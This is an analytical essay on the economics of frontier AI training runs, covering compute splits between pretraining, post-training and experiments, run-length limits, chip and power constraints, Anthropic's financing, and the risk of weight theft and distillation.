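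GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that its final training run was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5's. The main reason it gives is that OpenAI could get more for its money from post-training. Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, where pretraining costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling pretraining adds $400 million, while tripling post-training adds $4 million.

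Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer match the earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, so $22 million would achieve the same result as $202 million. It calls this a rough figure, based on limited data and dependent on the benchmark. The saving applies only to the final run. Once experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

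OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and had the benefits of both, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires many attempts, which are slower and more expensive with a large model, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more training tasks to make it work at that size. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, so releasing a good model in August was worth more to OpenAI than releasing a better one much later.

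### Reasoning and the cost of serving

Reasoning also gave developers a way to improve answers by spending money after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and on hard problems it often does better when it writes more of them. The developer pays for the extra steps with each request instead of up front, and can reserve them for customers who need them.

Better pretraining can make this reasoning cheaper. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who called GPT-5.5 a "faster, sharper thinker for fewer tokens" than GPT-5.4 at its launch in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-5.5 took no longer than GPT-5.4 to produce each token. A model that needs half as many tokens to reach an answer can cost twice as much per token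 without making the answer more expensive.

Larger models cost more per token to run, so developers often train a smaller one for longer. The balanced split that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this split doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls models designed with that cost in mind "inference-optimal".

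Under the corrected formula, a balanced run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP trains a model of about 635 billion parameters on 10.5 trillion tokens. A model half that size can reach the same loss if the developer trains it on about 26 trillion tokens, which takes 26 per cent more compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so halving the model's size halves the inference compute. This saving offsets the extra training compute after about 16 trillion tokens, counting both input and output. Shrinking the model further soon becomes a bad trade, because a quarter-size model would need 18 times as many training tokens as the balanced one, and about 4.5 times the training compute, to reach the same loss.

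Popular products favour smaller models, but they can also justify larger training runs. A company with many customers may spend 26 per cent more on training to halve the cost of serving them.

A developer can also train a large model and distill it into a smaller one for most customers. Epoch AI mentions this as a reason to doubt that inference costs did much to keep GPT-5 small. Or the developer can sell two models side by side. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Serving costs are less of an obstacle to a large run when only some customers need the large model.

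### Whether the returns have weakened

By late 2025, there was a reasonable case that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. OpenAI had followed GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. Epoch AI noted that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs were growing much faster. Despite its size, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth didn't clearly beat competitors' best models, and Transformer made a similar point about Grok 4. Reasoning models were doing well with far less pretraining. *How to update if pre-training is dead* includes an estimate that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 had 100 to 200 times less pretraining than GPT-4.5.

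OpenAI's figures later gave this case some support. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on Pachocki's post, reports that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, the company's pretraining barely improved between the release of GPT-4 in early 2023 and that of GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025. The products improved enormously over that time, and most of that improvement must have come from post-training and reasoning.

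This evidence comes mainly from what developers chose to build and how well it was received. It shows that money was better spent elsewhere, which can be true even if the returns to pretraining have not changed. Chips were also short in 2025. By You's estimate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". In any case, post-training could not keep producing gains from so little compute for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1 per cent of pretraining compute would use as much compute as pretraining within eight months.

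The best evidence that larger pretraining runs still produce better models comes from the models of 2026. Anthropic described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that leaked information placed Mythos in a new tier of models larger than Opus. It also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who speculated that Anthropic trained Mythos with around 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's training losses fell sharply after GPT-5.2, and in response to Pachocki's post, Raschka wrote that pretraining "is not plateauing". In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

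None of these sources gives a confirmed figure for training compute, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from size. Greenblatt based his guess on Anthropic's overall supply of chips. At the price used in the table, 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $2.5 billion, well above what Anthropic's budget suggests for its largest run, so either the guess is too high or the company got its compute much more cheaply. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but calculating the compute would also require the length of the run.

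OpenAI's chart has the same gap. It plots loss against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. The compute can't be worked out from the loss either, because nobody has published the floor, the lowest loss possible, for OpenAI's test code. If the floor is 0.6 and loss falls at the rate in the corrected formula, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to about 40 times the compute. With a floor of 0.7, it is equivalent to more than 1,000 times. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. According to the commentary on Pachocki's post, this is doubtful, though the test set is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period charted.

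The fall in loss shows that pretraining was still improving in 2026, and the "pretraining is dead" view of 2025 looks wrong. It doesn't show how much a larger run contributed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in both research and compute, without saying how much each contributed. Better methods and data can have the same effect as a much larger budget. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model designs to a 3.7-fold increase. Their runs used no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the proportions may be quite different for a large run. Magic claims a similar gain at a larger scale,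 saying it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around half a million dollars.

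## Why most research compute goes to experiments

Developers divide the same chips between experiments and final training runs, and the final runs get the smaller share. Estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai put that share at about 10 to 23 per cent.

### OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending from press reports about the company's 2024 finances. These put training compute at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion, and research compute at $1 billion "amortized over 'multiple years'", so the accounts showed only part of the research cost that year. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two, for a total of $5 billion.

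Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025, and got about $500 million, or 9.6 per cent of the total. Most of that was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million, and the full range runs from $130 million to $1.2 billion.

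Final runs' share of research compute stays low under other assumptions about the total. With a three-year spread, research compute is $6 billion and the share is 8 per cent. Even if the $3 billion for training were the whole budget, final runs would have taken only about 16 per cent of it. The press figures came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Similar reports about Anthropic proved fairly accurate. Epoch AI used them to estimate that the company spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, and Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives $7.33 billion from the prospectus.

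MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on compute. Denain and Wu compared those figures with the cost of the companies' final training runs. Developers pay for a model's compute months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

| Company | Spending period | Models released | Research compute | Final runs | Share |
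|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 – March 2025 | $5 billion | about $500 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | October 2024 – September 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs with their formula for converting FLOP into dollars. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different random values for utilisation and price to get a range of likely costs. It is unclear which utilisation they used for reinforcement learning, because the main text gives 5 to 20 per cent and the appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent. The lower range would make the reinforcement learning part of a run about three times as expensive.

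MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generation model. Denain and Wu estimate its cost at $18 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. That is too low, because the calculation excludes the video models' final runs but still counts the experiments behind them.

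MiniMax's total may also be too small. According to Epoch AI's comparison of company expenses, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for a full year that includes those months. If the missing quarter cost as much as an average quarter of 2025, MiniMax's share was about 17 per cent. Z.ai's share may be a little too high because its total covers only computing rented from other companies and leaves out hardware it owns.

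A company whose budget is growing fast is already experimenting for next year's larger models, but the method compares those experiments with this year's smaller final runs. If OpenAI's other $4.5 billion in 2024 had all gone to preparing final runs that cost $1.5 billion a year later, final runs would be 25 per cent of the combined cost, not 10. The low shares are therefore partly a result of growing budgets, and they could rise if budgets levelled off.

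These percentages are also shares of spending rather than of FLOP. Chips do less arithmetic per dollar in experiments because they sit idle between jobs, while engineers look for bugs, and after crashes. Engineers try hard to keep every chip busy during a final run. If experiments reached half the utilisation of final runs, the final runs' share would rise from 10 per cent of spending to about 18 per cent of FLOP at OpenAI, and from 22.6 to about 37 per cent at MiniMax. So experiments probably used most of the FLOP too, but by a smaller margin.

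### The filings of Anthropic and SpaceX

Press accounts of Anthropic's filing give no comparable split because, Tom's Hardware reports, the company treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Outsiders can't easily estimate the split with the method used for MiniMax, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how much compute it took to train its models.

The filing does show that research compute increasingly goes to running models as well as training them. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's staff use Claude to run experiments, generate training data and automate evaluations. At customer prices, this and other internal use has exceeded the monthly wage bill, excluding stock, since April 2026. Those prices include a profit margin, so the cost to Anthropic is lower. Still, some research compute in 2026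 does work that engineers would have done in 2022, and that alone would lower the share of compute that goes to final training runs.

In a filing quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2026), SpaceX, which now owns xAI, says it is training its next model, Grok 5, at its Colossus II data centre. It does not give the cost of the run in the quoted passage, but it says it rents data centre capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX could have used those chips for a larger run or more experiments of its own, so it presumably valued the rent more.

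### What the rest of the money buys

Much research compute goes to trial runs. Researchers test whether a new mix of training data is better by training two small models that differ only in their data and comparing the losses. They test changes to the model's design, the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the tasks used in reinforcement learning the same way. Before a final run, they also do larger trials, called derisking runs, to check that the chosen methods still work together closer to full size.

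Synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, takes up another part of the budget. A developer might have a model attempt a million mathematics problems and keep only the solutions that a checking program accepts. The rejected attempts use as much compute as the accepted ones. The chips are running an existing model, but the purpose is to train the next one.

The remainder includes basic research and complete models that the developer never releases. Epoch AI counted only models that OpenAI had released or announced, so a large run that failed, or one that produced a model for internal use, would be part of the other 90 per cent. The estimates therefore can't rule out a very expensive, undisclosed run.

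None of the three companies' figures separates these uses. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, projects that a leading developer will come to use 35 per cent of its computing for experiments, 20 per cent for synthetic data and 20 per cent for training runs, with most of the rest split between serving customers and running AI systems that do research. Training runs would then take about a quarter of the computing not used for customers, slightly above MiniMax's share. These figures are guesses, but they suggest what people who study the subject consider plausible.

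### Predicting a large run from small ones

Small runs are useful because loss falls predictably as compute increases. A developer planning a billion-dollar run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP could first use the same methods to train three models at 4 × 10²², 4 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same price per FLOP, these would cost $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. The corrected formula from Besiroglu and colleagues gives losses of 2.070, 1.985 and 1.929 for the three models.

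The developer subtracts an estimate of the lowest possible loss, 1.817, from each run's loss and plots the remainder against compute on logarithmic axes. The three points lie on a straight line. Extending the line to a hundred times more compute gives a predicted loss of 1.866 for the billion-dollar run. In practice, the points are noisy and the developer has to estimate the lowest loss from the same data, which takes more than three runs.

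The prediction is still useful once the large run has started. Engineers can compare the model's loss with the loss predicted from the smaller runs, and a growing gap is a reason to stop and look for a mistake before spending the rest of the budget.

Researchers can use the same procedure to rank ideas. They draw one line for the old method and another for the new, and compare them at the size of the planned run. Testing only at the smallest size is risky because some ideas help a small model and do nothing for a large one. Testing one idea at all three sizes costs $11.1 million, about 1 per cent of the final run. But developers have many ideas, and trying 200 at the smallest size, 40 at the middle size and 8 at the largest would cost $140 million. That total covers only ideas that researchers can test by measuring pretraining loss.

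Small runs predict other things less well, and some faults appear only at full size. In reinforcement learning, a small model may also never solve the hard tasks that a large one is supposed to learn from. This is part of why developers pay for expensive trial runs instead of relying only on the cheapest tests.

### How much a test is worth

Suppose a company plans a $500 million run with a 30 per cent chance of failure, meaning that it spends the whole sum and gets a model it can't use. The expected loss is $150 million. Tests that halve the chance of failure cut the expected loss to $75 million:

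(0.30 − 0.15) × $500 million = $75 million

So the company should pay at most $75 million for the tests, counting only the cost of the run. The 30 per cent is invented for the example, and the value of the tests also depends on what happens after a failure. If engineers notice the problem halfway through and stop, the tests are worth half as much. If the company has to repeat the run until it succeeds, with the same chance of failure each time, the tests cut the expected cost from $714 million to $588 million, so they are worth up to $126 million. If the delay from a failure also costs a billion dollars in lost profit, tests that halve the risk of a single run are worth up to $225 million.

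These sums justify a lot of testing, and they grow with the size of the run, so a company planning a larger run has reason to spend more on experiments first. But they are far smaller than the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on the rest of its research compute in 2024. Its final runs cost about $500 million, so eliminating even a 30 per cent risk of failure would have been worth only $150 million, before counting delays.

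The search for better methods probably explains more of the spending. By the corrected formula, a method that cuts the reducible loss by 10 per cent at every size improves a model as much as 80 per cent more compute would. On a $500 million run, the company would have to spend another $400 million to get the same improvement from compute alone. An experimental programme with a one in four chance of finding such a method is therefore worth up to about $100 million for that run. The company can also use the method in later runs, whereas the extra compute improves only one model.

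### The missing run of 2022

This could explain why there was no billion-dollar training run, even without the risk of theft. AI companies split their computing budgets among many jobs because a company that put everything into one run would have had no good way to choose its methods or catch its mistakes.

The estimates come from 2024 and 2025, and the shares may have been different in 2022. If they were similar, a billion-dollar final run would have needed a research compute budget of roughly $4 billion to $10 billion, a range OpenAI reached only in 2024. Anthropic spent $433 million on all its computing in 2023. Even if none of that had gone to serving customers, the same shares would have left about $40 million to $100 million for final runs. Cottier and colleagues' figure of $40 million for GPT-4 is at the bottom of that range. The explanation works less well for Google, which could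 have afforded both the experiments and the run.

Fear of theft, the commenter's explanation, could also lead to a low share for final runs. A company that feared for its weights, and thought its research was safer from theft, would move money from large runs into experiments. Z.ai's figures help to separate the two explanations. The company publishes the weights of its main language models for anyone to download, so it has little reason to worry about their theft, yet final runs took only about an eighth of its research compute. Z.ai is small and may differ from a leading American developer in other ways, but its example shows that a company can spend most of its research compute on other things even when it has little reason to fear weight theft.

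### What a rival can skip

Denain and Wu point out that if exploration accounts for most of the cost, a competitor who learns what worked can get similar results for much less money. If the OpenAI figures are right, a rival who knew every result of the $4.5 billion in other research could have repeated the final runs for about $500 million. In practice, the rival would also have to pay for its own tests, because methods that work on one company's chips and data may need changes on another's.

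This complicates the commenter's argument, because the spread of research results puts several times as much money at risk as weight theft, which endangers the cost of the final run. If results spread as easily as files, a company worried about copying would have more reason to cut its experiments than its final runs. Some results do spread easily, since competitors can work out methods from how the finished model behaves.

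If followers save on experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute than at the leading companies. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, which fits both this prediction and Anthropic's claim that MiniMax distilled Claude on a large scale. Z.ai's share, 12.3 per cent, is close to OpenAI's, although Z.ai was also well behind the leaders and had a research compute budget about 23 times smaller.

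Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and MiniMax's part of it is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Most of the gap between MiniMax and OpenAI disappears without Hailuo, whose cost is uncertain by a factor of ten, though excluding it isn't quite fair because OpenAI's figure includes a video model, Sora Turbo. The share is also an indirect test of copying, because a follower might save a great deal by learning from others, spend the savings on new experiments, and end up with the same share as a leader. A better test would compare what a leader and a follower each spent, including experiments, to reach the same level of ability.

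## How time, chips and capital limit one run

A developer that has finished its experiments still needs enough chips, for long enough, to carry out the final run. The compute in a run is the product of four numbers:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Chipmakers determine a chip's peak speed, and engineers already push utilisation as high as they can, so a much larger run mainly needs more chips or more time. Under the midpoint assumptions used earlier, a billion-dollar run needs 206,000 chips for 90 days, or about 51,000 for a year. On the 6,144 chips that Google used for PaLM, the same run would take more than eight years.

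### How long a run can sensibly last

A company that started an eight-year run in 2022 would finish in 2030, long after competitors had used newer chips to train better models in a few weeks. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long a run can last before this becomes a problem.

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants a finished model by a deadline, *T*. It buys the chips at time *S* and runs them until the deadline. The later it buys, the more calculation each dollar gets per year, because chips improve at some steady rate *g*:

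H(S) = H₀ × e^(gS)

The total compute per dollar by the deadline is this speed multiplied by the time left:

F = H(S) × (T − S)

Waiting makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. To find the best starting date, differentiate with respect to *S*:

dF/dS = H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1]

The best length for a run is 1/g years. If the planned run is longer than that, the bracket is positive and the developer would get more compute by starting later; if it is shorter, the developer would get more by starting earlier.

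Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years, which makes *g* 0.281 and the best length for a run 3.6 years. Waiting also gives a developer better algorithms and a larger budget, and each of these adds to *g* and shortens the best length. Algorithms had become 44 times more efficient over seven years, by the estimate they used, and training budgets were growing even faster.

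| What improves during the wait | Growth rate *g* per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The rows with budgets assume that a developer can't add chips once the run has started. If it can, it doesn't need to wait for a bigger budget, because it can put new money into the run as the money arrives. But the new chips would still use the training method chosen at the start. In a calculation added in May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues put the limit for that case at 10.2 months.

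These limits all take effect gradually. With chips and algorithms improving at the rates in the table, a two-year run gets about 86 per cent as much effective compute (FLOP adjusted for better algorithms) as the ideal 1.2-year run, and a three-month run gets about 45 per cent. A developer therefore loses more by stopping very early than by running somewhat too long, at least before counting sales missed while it waits.

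Epoch AI has since lowered the estimate for chips and algorithms from 1.2 years to 8.6 months (90 per cent confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months), mainly because it now thinks algorithms improve threefold a year rather than about 1.7-fold. It leaves out growing budgets because it believes developers can, with some engineering effort, add chips partway through a run. If budget growth is included, with spending on the largest runs rising 2.4-fold a year, the formula gives a limit of about 7 months at the newer rates.

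The length of actual training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. On that trend, runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, although the interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to maintain the same growth.

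In 2022, training runs were far shorter than the limit. Epoch AI's figures, extrapolated backwards, imply a run of about seven weeks that spring, and PaLM's took nine. If Google had run all 6,144 of PaLM's chips for 1.2 years, it would have had almost eight times PaLM's compute, but only a twentieth of the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a billion-dollar run at recent prices.

One reason to doubt the model is its estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, which Sevilla and colleagues consider their biggest uncertainty. Their original figure came from computer vision, not language models. Another reason is that the model assumes developers buy their chips. A developer who rents a small part of a large supply should wait until just before the deadline and then use far more chips for a short time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent, but mostly under multi-year contracts, so in this respect they are closer to owners.

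In the LessWrong comments on *The longest training run*, a reader objected that engineers save a run's progress regularly and can resume it with better methods. Resuming works for some improvements, such as better training data or a new kind of post-training, but a change to the model's basic design usually means starting again. The limit therefore probably still exists but is softer than the formula suggests.

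### Getting the chips to work together

A billion-dollar run lasting 8.6 months needs at least 71,000 chips as fast as the H800. The chips also have to work together on one model, which is harder than running separate jobs.

In pretraining, groups of chips process different pieces of text at the same time. At the end of each step they must combine their corrections to the weights, so that every group starts the next step with the same model. For a model the size of PaLM, the corrections take up as much space as the weights, about 1.1 terabytes. Suppose two data centres share a link that carries a terabit per second. Sending the corrections once takes about nine seconds. If each step's calculation takes ten seconds, the chips spend nearly half their time waiting. Engineers can overlap some of the sending with the calculation. They can also let each site do many steps before combining, which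 reduces the data sent but can make the model learn less from each step.

Developers prefer to put a large run on a single site because the links between chips inside one building are short and fast. Even there, adding more chips eventually helps very little. Each training step has to process more text to keep them all busy, and beyond a certain amount, the extra text hardly improves each step's correction to the model.

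Larger runs also break down more often. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook that Meta kept while training OPT on 128 servers with eight chips each, or 1,024 chips in total. Its engineers couldn't keep the run going for more than a day or two before something broke and someone had to find and fix it. If every chip in a 206,000-chip run caused problems as often, the run would stop every 7 to 14 minutes, and the engineers would spend most of their time restarting it. Runs of that size are practical only with more reliable equipment, spare servers, and software that automatically replaces a broken server and restarts from a recent saved copy.

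Electricity can also limit a run. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. They held the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, so each H100 needed roughly 1.1 kilowatts, including the equipment around it, and a run on 206,000 H100s would need about 230 megawatts. Two years earlier, the company had 0.2 gigawatts in total, and the same run would have needed about twice that capacity with the less efficient chips OpenAI had then.

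A site that can supply this much power takes years to prepare. The developer needs a large grid connection, permits, electrical equipment and a construction company ready to build. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its data centre partner Fluidstack avoided some of the wait by going to several companies that already controlled suitable sites. The five sites will each have 168 to 430 megawatts for computing equipment. Three could hold the whole 90-day run.

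### Whether a billion-dollar run was possible

In the spring of 2022, probably no developer could have started a billion-dollar run on the chips already installed for AI training. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the midpoint price used earlier, a 1.2-year run would have needed about 41,500 chips, nearly seven times as many as Google used for PaLM. A 90-day run would have needed 34 times as many as PaLM. Google might have managed the 1.2-year run by taking chips away from its other products, but there is no public count of its chips to check this against.

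Calculating the amortised cost leads to a similar result. A new cluster loses about a third of its value in 1.2 years, so using up $1 billion of hardware value in that time requires a cluster that cost about $3 billion. That is nearly four times the price of the hardware used to train GPT-4.

However, a company that ordered chips in 2022 could have had them reasonably soon. OpenAI had access to its first 100,000 or so H100-equivalents by the end of 2023, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled that year. There were so few large clusters in 2022 partly because hardly anyone had tried to buy one.

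By the end of 2025, physical limits no longer prevented a billion-dollar run. Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, and xAI's Colossus 1 in Tennessee had the equivalent of about 300,000. If engineers could use a whole site for one job, at the same utilisation as before, Rainier could finish the billion-dollar run in 37 days and Colossus 1 in 62. PaLM's chips did about as much work per hour as 2,000 H100s would at that utilisation, so Rainier has some 250 times their capacity.

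A $10 billion run would still have been very difficult. Over 90 days, it would have required about 2.1 million H100s, more than OpenAI had. Over 8.6 months, it would have required about 710,000, more than Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2 combined. xAI's planned expansion of Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million would make the longer run possible on one site.

The world's supply of chips isn't a direct limit on a billion-dollar run either. Epoch AI roughly estimates that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025, and the run would use just over 1 per cent of them for three months. But other people were already using those chips, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

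### Training or customers

A developer can also use its training chips to answer customers' requests. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in its prospectus that customer demand "exceeds available compute". The chips it uses for a training run could therefore often have earned money from customers instead.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion from customers and spent $2.4 billion on serving them, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent. At that rate, moving a billion dollars' worth of chips from serving customers to training would cost $6.8 billion in sales, before deducting the share that goes to the cloud companies that resell Claude. That would make a billion-dollar run one of the most expensive things the company could do.

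That figure is an upper estimate. The customers Anthropic can't serve probably pay less than average or want the model for less valuable work. The company can also rent replacement chips, as it did in the third quarter with its $5.0 billion of short-term computing. If replacements cost 50 per cent more than its own chips, the billion-dollar run costs $1.5 billion. The larger loss applies only when no replacements are available at a reasonable price.

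Growing demand also favours short runs. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion by May 2026. With that growth, a company that set aside a tenth of its chips in January for an eight-month run would have faced about five times the demand before the run was two thirds done. It could pause the run and use the chips to serve customers, but that would delay the new model and its revenue.

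### The money in 2022

Anthropic probably couldn't have paid for a billion-dollar run in 2022. Its founders had left OpenAI the year before and raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Even in 2023 its revenue was $41 million, Mint reports, about a tenth of what it spent on computing. It could hardly have borrowed the money, since lenders want borrowers to have enough income to repay them.

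OpenAI was somewhat better off because Microsoft supplied it with hardware, but it too had little revenue before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Both companies depended on investors believing in a market that didn't exist yet.

At $2.25 a chip-hour, Google spent only about $19 million on PaLM, though it could have afforded more. Something other than a lack of money must have limited its spending, such as doubts about what the model would earn, which could include a fear that others would copy it.

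### The money in 2026

Anthropic's later borrowing shows how much changed. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected to that programme, much of it arranged in early 2026, before the company's revenue rose sharply.

About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips. Broadcom, which earns money from the sale of the chips, covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit.

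Broadcom's promise made the loans cheaper. The largest part Broadcom backs, $24 billion, pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the $4.5 billion it doesn't back pays 8.5 per cent. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. Broadcom's support accounts for only part of that, because the lenders without it are also last in line for repayment.

The other $15.2 billion pays for the five data centres. Fluidstack will rent them from their owners and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

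Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of computing in the near term. That seems right for 2026, but the case is weaker evidence about Anthropic's own credit than the total suggests. Lenders put up only $4.5 billion of the chip money without Broadcom's backing, and even those lenders had a claim on the chips. Developers can borrow far more easily for computing equipment than for a particular training run. Lenders can take back chips and lease them to someone else, but they would struggle to sell a file of weights that may be out of date within a year and that anyone with a copy can use.

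Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it has borrowed. How much depends on what one counts:

- **At least $518 billion.** CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports this figure from a September draft of the prospectus. It covers six partners over about a decade, and Anthropic must pay about 80 per cent of it whether or not it uses the capacity, or has no right to cancel.
- **$782 billion to $807 billion.** The public filing of 26 October left the total blank, so Tom's Hardware added up the deals it named. The sum includes $125 billion to $150 billion of future TPU deliveries without a fixed price.
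- **$895.4 billion, then $900.9 billion.** Anthropic gave the first total on 2 November, as Rijo reports, and the second on 10 November. They cover purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September. Mint says another $150 billion to $175 billion of deals have no fixed dollar amount and come on top.

The last totals aren't all firm. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on cancellation rights or on conditions such as financing and official approval. The remaining $682 billion or so is still about ten times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Much of it isn't due for many years, as some contracts run to 2045. The company owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs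 as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Anthropic can afford a billion-dollar run. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Anthropic (2026) says it received about $91.6 billion from its public offering and sold a further $26.0 billion of shares to chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. That makes about $250 billion before fees and later spending, of which a billion-dollar run would take 0.4 per cent.

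The later bills are a bigger worry. Infobae puts the payments due by the end of 2030 at about $447.5 billion, so the money in hand covers a little over half, and customers or lenders will have to provide the rest. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* also forecasts that the company's move towards buying its own chips will absorb much of its cash. A sharp fall in revenue could therefore bring back the shortage of capital.

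These contracts change what a training run costs. In 2022, a developer considering a billion-dollar run would have had to find a new billion dollars. In 2026, Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums even if the chips stand idle, so the real cost of a run on those chips is the value of their other possible uses. That cost is high while customers want more than Anthropic can supply. If demand fell short of the capacity Anthropic has contracted for, it could use the spare chips for a very large run at almost no extra cost.

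## How a trained model can be stolen or imitated

A company that spends a billion dollars on a training run may still lose much of the benefit to people who paid nothing toward it. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, but this takes a break-in or a dishonest insider. Anyone with an account can try distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers to reproduce some of its abilities.

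### The file and what it takes to use it

A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte when stored at one byte per parameter, which is common for models in use. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer the whole file in a little over two hours. Training the same model on ten times as much text costs ten times as much in compute but produces a file of the same size. If the training run cost a billion dollars, that would be $1,000 for each megabyte of the file.

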